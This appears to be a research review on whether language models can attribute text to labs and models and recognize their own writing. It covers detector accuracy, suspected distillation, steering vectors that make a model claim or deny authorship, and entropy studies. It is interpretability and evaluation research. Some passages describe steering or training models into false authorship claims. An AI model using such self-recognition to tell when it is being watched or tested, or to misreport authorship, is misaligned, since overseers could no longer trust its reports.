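Fable, Opus and Argon almost always recognized text from the three biggest labs. Opus did about equally well on texts of every length and on op-eds in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese.

These percentages are the share of a lab's texts that a detector traced to that lab, not how often the detector was right when it named that lab. Fable named Anthropic for 587 texts, but Claude models had written only 297 of them, or 51 percent. When it named OpenAI, it was right 39 percent of the time. Nearly all the wrong answers were about texts from the eight smaller labs, which supplied 21 of the 34 models that wrote the texts, while Fable got the lab wrong for only two of the 973 texts from the big three.

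GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at telling AI text from human text, but it was poor at identifying which lab's model wrote a text. It named OpenAI for 83 percent of OpenAI's texts, but also for about 70 percent of everyone else's. Sol and DeepSeek named either OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text, much as models from 2025 had attributed almost everything to GPT or Claude.

### The cues that detectors cite

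Fable, Opus and Argon largely agreed about how each big lab's models write. They described GPT's news articles as cautious, hedging claims and pointing out gaps in the evidence without filling them. GPT's stories and op-eds rely on aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and tends to end stories quietly, sometimes with a callback to the opening. Gemini stacks adjectives, uses clichés and intensifiers, and invents named sources and quotations for its news articles.

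They also cited punctuation. GPT omits the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. One detector attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash with 40 percent confidence. It explained that the story's style could fit several models, but the mixed apostrophes pointed to Gemini.

Direct counts support some of these descriptions. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, measured habits in slightly older models from the same labs. Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often as human writers, and GPT-6 Astra wrote 12 times as often as they did about what things are not. Claude's most extreme habit was the comparison "less X, more Y", which it used at 82 times the human rate.

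The cues a model cites may not be the ones that produced its answer. Punctuation is also easy to change, but there is evidence that a model's style involves more than punctuation. Carnegie Mellon University reported, in its account of the classifier study *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, that the styles of five models stayed distinct even after their text was rephrased, translated or summarized. The researchers themselves were only 60 to 70 percent accurate at telling two models apart.

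### When models write alike

Several studies have found that models from different labs write increasingly alike. Desai and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues (2025), which found that different models' writing is very similar, and other work showing that AI stories converge on similar narratives. If the models' texts were alike in every feature, nobody could tell which lab's model wrote a given text.

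Claude, GPT and Gemini models evidently still differ in style by lab. Desai and colleagues checked this with Burrows' Delta, a standard measure of how much two writers' styles differ. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 features such as dashes and sentence length, put the counts on a common scale, and averaged the differences between each pair of models. In all three kinds of writing, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab. Models can apparently converge on the same ideas and plots while differing in small words and punctuation.

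Fable, Opus and Argon attributed most texts by the newest models from some smaller labs to Claude or GPT. Each attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and none ever named the right lab for either model. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and the two newest MiniMax models to GPT.

One possible cause is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, which can pass on style as well as abilities. The evidence is strongest for Kimi K3, because Fable had recognized its predecessors, naming Moonshot for 93 percent of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77 percent of Kimi K2.6's. According to reports that Desai and colleagues cite, US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported that Moonshot ran a distillation campaign against Claude between May and July 2026, and K3 came out that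 July. Anthropic also reported a 17-day campaign by Z.ai in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August. But Fable had recognized few texts by earlier GLM models, so its errors on GLM-5.3 are weaker evidence that the style changed.

Detectors might also name a famous lab whenever they don't recognize a writer. Opus and Argon probably do this to some extent, since they attributed 88 and 93 percent of Kimi K2's texts to Claude as well. But they cited far more of Claude's traits in K3's texts than in K2's, and Burrows' Delta, which doesn't depend on detectors' guesses, also places K3 close to Claude. Two random halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart on this measure. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were only slightly farther than that from the nearest big-lab model, at 0.21 to 0.24, while earlier models from the same labs were at least 0.27 away.

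Part of the shift toward Claude comes from a dense writing style that recent models from several labs share. When Desai and colleagues adjusted for six measures of that style, the shift shrank by about half for Kimi K3 and by about 30 percent for GLM-5.3, but both models were still closest to Claude.

None of this proves deliberate distillation. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31 percent of filtered web text from August 2026 was AI-generated, so a model trained on recent web pages will pick up other models' styles anyway. Whatever the cause, recognition by style becomes harder as two models' distributions approach each other, because each token gives less evidence about which of them wrote it. A Claude model that attributes Kimi K3's text to Claude may be right that the style resembles Claude's but wrong about the author.

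### Why detectors can't name recent models

Fable named the exact model for only 11 percent of the texts, and it did much better on older models. Of the 34 models that wrote the texts, three came out before mid-2025, and Fable was right about 64 percent of their texts. For the seven from the second half of 2025, it was right about roughly a quarter, a figure inferred from its overall score. The other 24 came out in 2026. Fable named the right model for one of their 1,792 texts, and Opus for none. The detectors tended to name an older model from the same lab instead.

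Desai and colleagues suggest that recognition depends on how much of a writer's text the detector saw in training, which would explain the pattern. Almost none of a model's writing is public before its release. Afterward, people post its output, quote it and complain about its habits, often mentioning the model by name, so a detector trained a year or two later can learn to connect the name with the style. If the detector was trained in the same months as the model, its training data contains little of the model's writing but may contain a great deal by the model's predecessors, so it names one of those.

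A language model doesn't seem to recognize another model's text just because its training data extends past that model's release. Fable's training data runs to June 2026, and eight of the 24 models from 2026 came out between January and April. Fable still named the right model for at most one text from those eight models.

The paper's results for human authors, whose exposure researchers can measure more directly, support the explanation. On Reddit, Fable named the account behind 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, but only 2 percent of comments by people with no such activity. It also named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so Fable must have relied on what it had learned about the reviewers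 elsewhere, including their research interests. A person's writing accumulates under the same name for decades, whereas a model's name covers a single version that may have a successor within months.

Lack of exposure may not be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came out less than four weeks apart, and models released that close together may write so similarly that no amount of exposure would let a detector tell them apart. Testing later detectors on the same texts would help distinguish the two explanations. If lack of exposure is the main problem, models trained in 2027 or 2028 should be able to name many of the models from 2026.

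### A model's own texts

The exposure explanation implies that a new model should be able to learn what its lab's older models sound like, but have little chance to learn from published text what is distinctive about its own writing. Pretraining ends before the finished model exists, so the pretraining data can't include the finished model's output, though it may include plenty from its predecessors. Post-training can involve text the model generates, but that text need not be labeled with the model's name.

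Four of the five detectors were also among the 34 writers, so the results include how well they judged their own texts. The table shows, for each of these writers, how often a detector named the right lab.

| Texts written by | The writer itself as detector | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 97% | – | at least 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
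| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 100% | 99% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 15% | 9% | 0% |

(Argon's figure for Opus is the lowest that its total for all Claude texts allows.)

None of the four had an advantage on its own texts. Opus was worse than both Fable and Argon at tracing its own writing to Anthropic, and Argon was worse than both Claude models at tracing its own writing to Google. The samples are small (Opus was wrong on 12 of 74 texts), so these results are stronger evidence against an advantage than for models being especially bad at judging themselves. Fable wrote none of the texts, so its near-perfect score on Claude texts is entirely for the writing of other Claude models.

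Opus never correctly named the exact model behind a text when that model was released in 2026, even when it was Opus itself. It recognized Claude's general style in 96 percent of Claude texts, but showed no ability to tell its own text from a recent sibling's. A model that says it wrote a text may likewise be recognizing only its lab's style, in which case it would be wrong whenever a sibling wrote the text. For the same reason, a character that used this skill on its surroundings could learn at most which lab's model was probably writing them.

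These results don't rule out other kinds of self-recognition, because the models had to give a name. A model might recognize its own text without being able to name itself, as when GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name. A fairer test would show a model one of its own texts beside a sibling's answer to the same prompt and have it pick its own. Published writing would be of little help to a new model in this test, but the model might be able to use its own next-token probabilities, which differ at least slightly from its sibling's.

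## What happens inside a model when it claims or denies authorship?

Researchers can read and change the numbers an open model computes, so they can look directly for the cues behind its judgments about authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery did this with Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small post-trained model that Meta released in 2024, and with its base model. Every text came from a separate conversation, so the model could not have checked it against what it had been about to write, which is the mechanism that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes.

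### Length and perplexity as cues

The texts were XSUM and CNN/DailyMail summaries, continuations like those in Laine and colleagues' tests, and answers from Dolly. In Dolly, people summarized Wikipedia articles or extracted facts from them. In pairwise tests, Llama could tell its own text from human text in all four collections, and from other models' text in all but the continuations.

Part of this success came from length. Llama's CNN/DailyMail summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and it tended to claim the longer text. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same number of characters, Llama lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from that of other post-trained models. It could still recognize human text as not its own, though usually less well than before. The exception was Dolly, where the human answers were longer than Llama's. Length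 had been misleading Llama there, so trimming improved its accuracy.

The base model also used length, but in the wrong direction. It attributed the longer texts to someone else, although its own summaries were longer than the human ones. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the post-trained model had learned from its training that it writes at length, which would make length a legitimate clue to its own style. But the quality heuristic could produce the same choices, because a model trained to favor longer answers would claim them even if it had learned nothing about its own style.

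Perplexity would often have been a better cue. Llama's continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99 percent of pairs, so picking the less surprising text would have been right in almost all of them. But Llama's judgments barely tracked perplexity. Across all collections and rival authors, the two texts' relative perplexity had a correlation of at most 0.16 with Llama's relative probability of claiming them. Most of the correlations were in the wrong direction, with Llama slightly more likely to claim the more surprising text.

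### Judging one text at a time

Ackerman and Panickssery also showed the models one text at a time. They counted a judgment as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the matching human text, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Texts | Pairs in which Llama's text had lower perplexity | Post-trained model correct | Base model correct | Post-trained model correct without the article or instructions |
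|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 80% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | 54% | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Dolly | 64% | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Continuations | 99% | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

The post-trained model's result on Dolly was not statistically distinguishable from chance, and its other three results were modest. The base model performed at chance in every test.

The last column gives results for prompts that contained only the text to be judged. Accuracy on the one-sentence XSUM summaries fell well below chance, so the model could still partly tell the two authors apart but tended to mistake each for the other. When the prompt included the article, the model may have considered which facts it would have put in a summary. The continuations were much longer, at about 400 tokens, and the model needed no context to judge them.

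Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model can recognize its own text only after gaining experience with its own output in post-training. The base model's failure fits this conclusion, but base models are generally poor at answering questions about themselves, so this one could fail the test even if its internal activity distinguished the texts.

### Building an authorship vector

Each layer of a model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token and adds it to that token's running total, called the residual stream. In Llama3-8b, this total has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The total at the last position after the last layer determines the next token. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so moving the total along that direction makes the model act as if the concept were more or less present.

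To find a direction for authorship, Ackerman and Panickssery started with 734 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and with high confidence. Each pair had one text by the model and one by a human. The researchers asked the model about each text again in a multiple-choice format, with options such as "Someone else" and "Me", varying the wording and balancing which letter meant "Me". The model answered correctly about 68 percent of the time, and they kept the 290 pairs in which it judged both texts correctly.

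At each layer, and for each of the last ten tokens, they averaged the residual stream h over the model's own texts and subtracted the average over the human texts:

v = mean(h for own texts) − mean(h for human texts)

This difference could include things unrelated to authorship, such as a preference for one answer letter. They therefore built a second vector, n, from simple prompts that told the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" and "He". They then removed the part of v that pointed along n:

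v − (v · n)n

Here n has length 1. For example, if v is (0.8, 0.6) and n is (1, 0), the result is (0, 0.6), which has no component along n.

The Tuned Lens, a tool that estimates which words an internal vector makes more likely, linked the resulting vector to "my", "I" and "match", and the opposite direction to "their", "different" and "other". Vectors built separately from the three summary collections pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Their similarity to the vector from the continuations was only about 0.5.

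### Changing the answer

Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model answers. At layers 14 to 16, moderate steering made the model claim every text as its own. Subtracting the vector made it deny writing any of them. Steering also worked on open-ended questions. When asked who wrote a news passage about election lawsuits, the model normally guessed a journalist, but with steering it replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

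This shows that the vector can produce a claim of authorship, but not that the model normally uses it. To test that, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector's component from the residual stream at layer 16, replacing h with h − (h · v)v. The model then claimed under 30 percent of texts, down from about 50 percent. Removing the component did not affect unrelated tasks with the same answer format, or the base model's authorship judgments. So the post-trained model seems to use this direction when it claims a text. But its claims fell whether or not it had written the text, so the direction affects how often the model claims texts, and not necessarily how well it can tell its own texts from others.

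### Changing how the model reads a text

In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector to every token of the text being judged, rather than at the answer position. They call this "coloring" the text. The model became more likely to claim texts colored in the positive direction and less likely to claim those colored in the negative direction. In the pairwise test, coloring could change which of the two texts the model picked.

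The pairwise result is the paper's best evidence that the vector does more than promote a particular answer. The possible answers were "1" and "2", so a simple push toward words like "me" would not have favored either one. The model must have connected the change in one text with the question of which text it wrote.

In unaltered text, the direction has a much smaller effect. When the researchers removed it from the texts' tokens, the model became less confident in the correct answer in 53 to 58 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean no effect. How strongly a text activated the direction was only weakly correlated with the model's judgment. The correlations had magnitudes of about 0.11 to 0.14, which explains 1 to 2 percent of the variation.

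### Does the vector represent the model's own style?

Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the vector simply made the model more agreeable. They used it to steer the model during an unrelated yes/no task about recognizing people's names. At layer 16, adding the vector had no effect, while subtracting it pushed the answers modestly toward "no". They suggest that the vector represents "self" versus "not self", and that "not self" overlaps with negation in general.

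Ackerman and Panickssery also tried individual prompts, which are weaker evidence but show that the vector affects more than authorship. Steering made the model claim to be Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot. It did not make the model choose "I" as the Roman numeral for five, so the vector was not just promoting that letter. But some unrelated preferences had survived the cleaning. When asked for the Roman numeral for one, with "V" as option A and "I" as option B, the steered model wrongly chose A. With very strong steering, it kept repeating "I am good", and they note that "good" seems to be part of what the vector represents.

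The link with "good" is a problem because models often claim whichever text seems better. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, such as advice on regaining control of one's life, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. Coloring a text might therefore lead the model to claim it by making it seem more like a good assistant's answer.

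The vector is also ambiguous because it was built only from texts the model had judged correctly, so the true author always matched the answer the model was about to give. The average difference could reflect features of the text, the coming answer or both. Comparing human texts the model wrongly claimed with human texts it correctly rejected would help separate the two.

The pattern across layers suggests that both are involved. In layers 4 to 6, the model's own texts activated the authorship vectors more than human texts did, even when the prompt contained no question. This also happened in the base model. Between layers 14 and 16, activation at the answer position became strongly correlated with whether the model claimed the text. This correlation appeared only in the post-trained model, and only when the prompt included the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

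The base model's activity therefore distinguished the texts, but its answers did not reflect the difference. Post-training seems to have connected the signal to the answer. The signal may be about AI text in general, since the researchers found the vector by comparing the model's text only with human text. The length results also suggest this, because trimming the texts left Llama mostly unable to tell its own from those of other post-trained models.

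### When internal activity separates texts but answers do not

Later studies found larger gaps between how well a model's internal activity and its stated answers identify its own text. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four models with up to 8 billion parameters write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They averaged each model's activations over a summary and trained a linear classifier to tell the model's summaries from human ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier ranked a random summary by the model above a random human one 99 percent of the time, even when the model wasn't shown the article. Ackerman and Panickssery's slightly older Llama, which was shown the article, had answered correctly for 61 percent of the BBC summaries in XSUM.

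Ardoin and colleagues also tested perplexity as a cue. It worked almost as well as the classifier when the model had the original prompt (99 percent), but no better than guessing without it (48 percent). The classifier must therefore have used something other than the text's overall perplexity.

In *Cognitive Surgery* (also known as *From Implicit to Explicit*), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap between models' internal representations and their answers about authorship. They compared how three models of about 8 billion parameters, human experts and ChatGPT answered questions. In the models' last layer, texts from different sources formed largely separate clusters, but when the models were asked about the authorship of single texts, their average accuracy was between 39 and 49 percent.

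Zhou and colleagues blame a loss of information when the model converts its final internal state into token probabilities, but this explanation is doubtful. The model first uses the few thousand numbers in that state to compute scores for more than 100,000 tokens. Converting the scores into probabilities loses only a constant added to all of them, so the full set of probabilities can preserve nearly everything in the state. But a yes/no answer depends only on the difference between two scores, which measures the state along a single direction. If authorship information lies mostly in other directions, most of it won't affect the answer.

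For their intervention, they use labeled examples to find the 64 directions that best capture the final-layer states for the model's own texts, and another 64 for texts by others. For a new text, they measure how much of the model's state lies in each set of directions and attribute the text to the source whose set captures more. They then push the state strongly toward the token for that answer, so that the model outputs it. The table shows accuracy before and after the intervention.

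| Own text compared with text by | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 46.2% → 99.5% | 45.0% → 67.3% | 63.6% → 98.3% |
| ChatGPT | 32.9% → 94.3% | 50.0% → 76.1% | 38.2% → 95.0% |
| Qwen | – | 49.7% → 63.5% | 45.4% → 86.3% |
| Llama | 31.9% → 65.7% | – | 48.0% → 72.5% |
| DeepSeek | 46.7% → 73.5% | 50.0% → 60.0% | – |

The decision comes from a classifier that Zhou and colleagues built with the correct labels, and the second step just makes the model repeat it. The improved scores show that the model's internal states contain information about authorship, but not that the model has learned to use it, though Zhou and colleagues describe the process as awakening a hidden awareness in the model. Qwen's states also separated its own text from human or ChatGPT text much better than from Llama's or DeepSeek's.

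### What a classifier can and cannot show

A successful classifier may have found ordinary differences in wording that are visible in the model's activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this for a related question, whether a human or an AI wrote a text, using German texts and six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. On short chat messages, classifiers trained on internal activations typically ranked an AI text above a human one about 83 percent of the time. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did so 89 percent of the time.

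The models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training made them worse on average, although results varied between models and kinds of text. For example, Qwen3-8B's probabilities ranked AI newspaper text as more AI-like than human newspaper text about 40 percent of the time before post-training and 24 percent after. Ackerman and Panickssery had found the opposite for self-recognition, with only the post-trained model doing better than chance. Laubrock suggests that post-training may improve a model's recognition of its own text while worsening its judgments about AI text in general.

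The gap can also appear in much larger models. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged German chat messages, some of which they had written. GPT-5.4 called at most 7 percent of its own messages AI-written, and Opus at most 14 percent. Yet Opus's confidence ratings were higher for AI messages than for human ones 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt.

To see whether training could change how a model uses this information, Laubrock further trained OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts. The model then ranked AI text above human text about 94 percent of the time for new newspaper texts and 84 percent for textbook summaries. Training with random labels left both scores near 50 percent. But on chat messages, the model trained on correct labels fell to about 34 percent, because the features that marked AI news did not mark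 AI chat messages the same way. Classifiers trained on the model's activations still separated the chat messages about as well as before, so the training had changed how the model used its internal information much more than it had changed the information itself. This may also be why St. Amand and colleagues could so easily train models to claim another model's text.

### The same question in a larger model

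G. followed Ackerman and Panickssery's method with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct instead of their 8-billion-parameter model. When the model was shown one summary at a time, it gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones, and its accuracy was 90 percent. The test used only 20 summaries of each kind, but the model was clearly better at answering the question than the smaller one.

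G. then steered the model along a direction related to its uncertainty about the next token. Steering one way at all positions raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99 for both its own and human summaries, and steering the other way lowered it to about 0.05 for both. Much of the effect came from tokens before the summary. Steering those tokens alone raised the probability of "Me" for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71, so the model was already more inclined to claim a text before reading any of it. Steering only the summary's tokens, either way, made the model stop claiming its own text. It never made the model claim human text, whereas the coloring in the smaller model did.

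No single internal measurement that G. tried correlated much above 0.6 with the model's answers. G. concludes that the judgment probably combines several overlapping signals, so neither this direction nor the authorship vector is likely to explain it fully.

The larger model's claims suggest that "me" meant the default assistant's style more than actual authorship. It claimed summaries by its base model about as readily as its own. It gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for summaries it had written while playing a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written while playing a pirate.

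## Does a model react to its own text without being asked?

A model might process its own text differently even when nobody asks who wrote it. To test this, G. and Lindsey gave models text from different sources and measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's next-token predictions.

G. and Lindsey started from a hypothesis about what post-training changes. A base model never reads its own output during pretraining, so pretraining doesn't train it to recognize that output, but an assistant's words become its next input. A model that recognized its own words might benefit from predicting more confidently, because each randomly sampled token adds noise to the answer it has to continue. It might also commit early to a topic. They describe this as a possible shift from simulation to enaction, meaning from predicting what a character would say to acting as that character.

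### Chat answers and web text

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats when it processed its own side of a chat, compared with 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without chat formatting. An entropy of 0.02 nats results when one token has a probability of about 99.7 percent and a single alternative has the rest, while 1.74 nats is equivalent to an even choice among nearly six tokens.

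This contrast is weak evidence of recognition, because the two kinds of text differ in much more than authorship. A chat answer follows a question that narrows its content, and post-training has pushed the model toward a particular way of answering. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, the exponential of the average entropy per token. In the Llama models they tested, this number was typically two to five times lower after post-training. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

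Chat markers also affect how certain a model is. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that post-trained models had lower entropy early in their answers when the same requests were given with the usual chat template than without it. A model could therefore be very certain in its own turn without being sensitive to who wrote the words there.

G. and Lindsey also compared the two sides of simulated conversations, in which the model being tested wrote the assistant's turns and a small Qwen model wrote the user's. All five models they tested had lower entropy on the assistant's turns, but this comparison can't separate the effect of authorship from that of role either.

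### Five models reading each other's answers

To separate the effects of authorship and formatting, G. and Lindsey collected answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes, from Llama and four other post-trained models: Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Llama then read every answer in the assistant turn, in the user turn and with no chat formatting. Its average entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant turn. Placing an answer in the assistant turn also lowered entropy, whichever model had written it, so authorship and formatting each had an effect.

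Two results suggest that Llama's answers were not simply easier to predict than the others. Llama's base model read the same texts and had nearly the same entropy on all of them. G. and Lindsey then had all five post-trained models read all the answers in the assistant turn, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers had been the easiest to predict, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on those. If each model's lowest entropy had fallen on one of the five sets of answers at random, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on their own answers about once in 3,125 times.

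The lower entropy reflects how the model responds to what it has read, because the mathematics of sampling does not guarantee it. When another source writes a text, the mismatch between that source's distribution and the model's adds to the model's average surprisal. But the model computes entropy before it sees the next token, so nothing requires it to be more certain after its own words than after someone else's.

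The gap was much smaller than the one between chat and web text. For models of about 70 billion parameters, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token, so the effective number of plausible next tokens was roughly 10 to 50 percent higher when a model read other models' answers than when it read its own.

### Larger models show a larger gap

G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with two or three post-trained models at each of four sizes. The gap was essentially absent near 2 billion parameters, where models had about the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly more. It grew at 8 and 30 billion and was largest near 70 billion. The paper's abstract describes entropy on a model's own text as three to four times lower "across model families and size classes", which doesn't fit the result for the smallest models.

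The choice of comparison texts may also explain why the small models showed no gap. According to the paper's description, these texts came from the same five large models throughout, so a 2-billion-parameter model's writing was compared with that of models more than ten times its size. If larger models write more orderly and predictable text, this could have hidden some of the effect.

Small models' activations contain information about authorship. Ardoin and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B ranked the model's own summaries above human ones 98.6 percent of the time, even without the original article. Telling a model's text from human text is easier than telling it from another model's, but the result suggests that information about authorship could be present in a small model without affecting its certainty.

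### When the gap appears in training

The developers of OLMo 3 32B released versions from each stage of training, so G. and Lindsey could see when the gap appeared. After pretraining, the model went through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to predict example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learned from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it wrote its own answers and received a reward when they passed a check.

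The table compares each version's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on the five large models' text.

| Version | Text in the assistant turn | Text in the user turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower on own text | Higher on own text |
| After preference optimization | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
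| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have tied the effect to the assistant turn, and preference optimization then extended it to other formats. However, each version was tested on its own output, so both the model and the text changed between stages. The base model's text may also be more varied than the polished answers it was compared with, which could hide a gap. The stages may also interact. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on these models, found that reinforcement learning improved their reasoning models more when it followed preference optimization than when it came directly after supervised fine-tuning.

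The early gap is surprising because the first two stages train a model mainly on text from other sources. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for OLMo 3. In 125,000 of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs relied on a GPT model's judgments.

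OLMo showed the effect before it began learning from its own attempts. This is unexpected if models learn to recognize their own text because it helps them when their output becomes their input, since the effect should then depend on practice with that output. Ackerman and Panickssery had similarly concluded that explicit recognition depends on such practice.

G. and Lindsey offer two possible explanations. One is that the key factor is how developers select the training answers, for example by human preference or by whether the answers solve a task. The other is that post-training typically trains only the assistant's side of a conversation, which makes the model more confident there. Its answers then contain fewer surprising tokens. If unsurprising input makes a model still more certain, a small initial gain in confidence could lead to further gains.

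Off-policy training can provide the initial gain. Yang and colleagues measured how much each training stage narrowed the predictions of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, when it wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut the effective number of next tokens by 42 percent and preference optimization cut it by 21 percent. In the 13-billion version, the cuts were 15 and 26 percent. These figures measure the model's general certainty and don't compare its own text with anyone else's.

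A simpler possibility is that a model needs no practice on its own text to react to it. Even if others wrote all its training text, the model learns its own distribution, and only its own samples follow that distribution exactly. If the model's certainty depends on how surprising its input is, its own text could stand out.

### How surprise affects certainty

G. and Lindsey first looked for a link between surprise and entropy in Llama's base model. As the model continued web text, its entropy stayed roughly level at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. So even a base model becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens.

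Yang and colleagues found that entropy often falls during generation in both base and post-trained models. They sampled at temperature 1 but drew only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 90 percent of the probability. This cutoff makes the text less surprising than the full distribution predicts, which may be why entropy fell in their experiments but stayed level in the base model sampled at temperature 1 without it. When they replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the number of plausible next tokens jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing.

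To measure the link more precisely, G. and Lindsey kept the context fixed and changed only one token. They recorded the entropy H of the model's distribution, added one token from that distribution and recorded the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to quite unlikely. They tested the post-trained Llama on 20 chat prompts, at the point where its answer would begin, and on 50 passages of web text. They also tested the base model on the web passages.

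If S is the surprise of the added token and ΔH = H′ − H is the change in entropy, the results roughly fit a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The fraction (S − H)/H is the token's excess surprise, which is positive if the token is more surprising than average under the model's predictions. The slope a measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise. The intercept β is the relative change in entropy after a token with zero excess surprise.

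The slope was similar in all three conditions. The intercept was near zero on web text for both models but strongly negative on the chat prompts.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.53, 0.37, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of 1.00 nats. The table uses made-up values, with a set to 0.2 in both settings and β set to 0 for web text and −0.3 for chat.

| Probability of the added token | Surprise S (nats) | Excess surprise (S − H)/H | New entropy, web text (nats) | New entropy, chat (nats) |
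|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.37 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 0.37 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | +1.98 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

The second token is about as surprising as expected. Adding this token leaves entropy unchanged on web text but lowers entropy by 30 percent in chat. In this example, only a rare token raises entropy in chat.

When a model samples its own tokens at temperature 1, excess surprise averages zero, so only β can shift entropy on average. If β is near zero, entropy should stay level on average, as it did when the base model continued web text. If β is negative, entropy should fall even when the tokens are no less surprising than expected.

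The negative β may have little to do with recognition. All the chat measurements came from the start of an answer, where the first word often settles how the rest of the sentence goes. The web passages had no equivalent point. The experiment also had no condition in which the assistant turn already contained another author's words. The difference in β could therefore come from the chat format or from measuring at the start of an answer.

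Authorship is more likely to matter through excess surprise. Another model's words will often be more surprising than the reading model predicts, and this raises the reading model's entropy.

G. and Lindsey then tested whether the model's internal representation of surprise affects its certainty. They grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. Steering the activations toward the average for surprising tokens raised the model's entropy, and steering toward the average for unsurprising tokens lowered it.

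Llama's activations also contain a readable estimate of its own entropy, but the estimate barely affects its predictions. Steering it across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. The steering results therefore support a causal role for surprise in particular, but they don't show how much of the gap between a model's own text and other text comes from surprise.

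### Settling on a topic before the first word

A model can also be uncertain which topic to write about. G. and Lindsey gave Llama and its base model eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. On every prompt, the post-trained model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did and named fewer different topics overall.

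The chat format contributes to this narrowing. Yun and colleagues asked a post-trained model for 1,024 random news headlines. The headlines covered sports, health, politics and other subjects when the prompt was a plain instruction, but were overwhelmingly about science when it used the full chat template. Across five models and three tasks (news, travel and books), the template reduced variety in 12 of 15 comparisons. Even plain-text labels for the user and assistant reduced variety, though less than the full template.

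A model could choose the same food almost every time without choosing it before writing its first word. It could make the choice only when it reaches the food's name, with one name far more likely than the rest. The same paper's work on whether a model can report a prefill provides better evidence of early commitment, since it suggests that the model stores an intended topic while reading the user's prompt. G. and Lindsey also cite earlier research in which Claude chose a rhyme before writing the words that led up to it.

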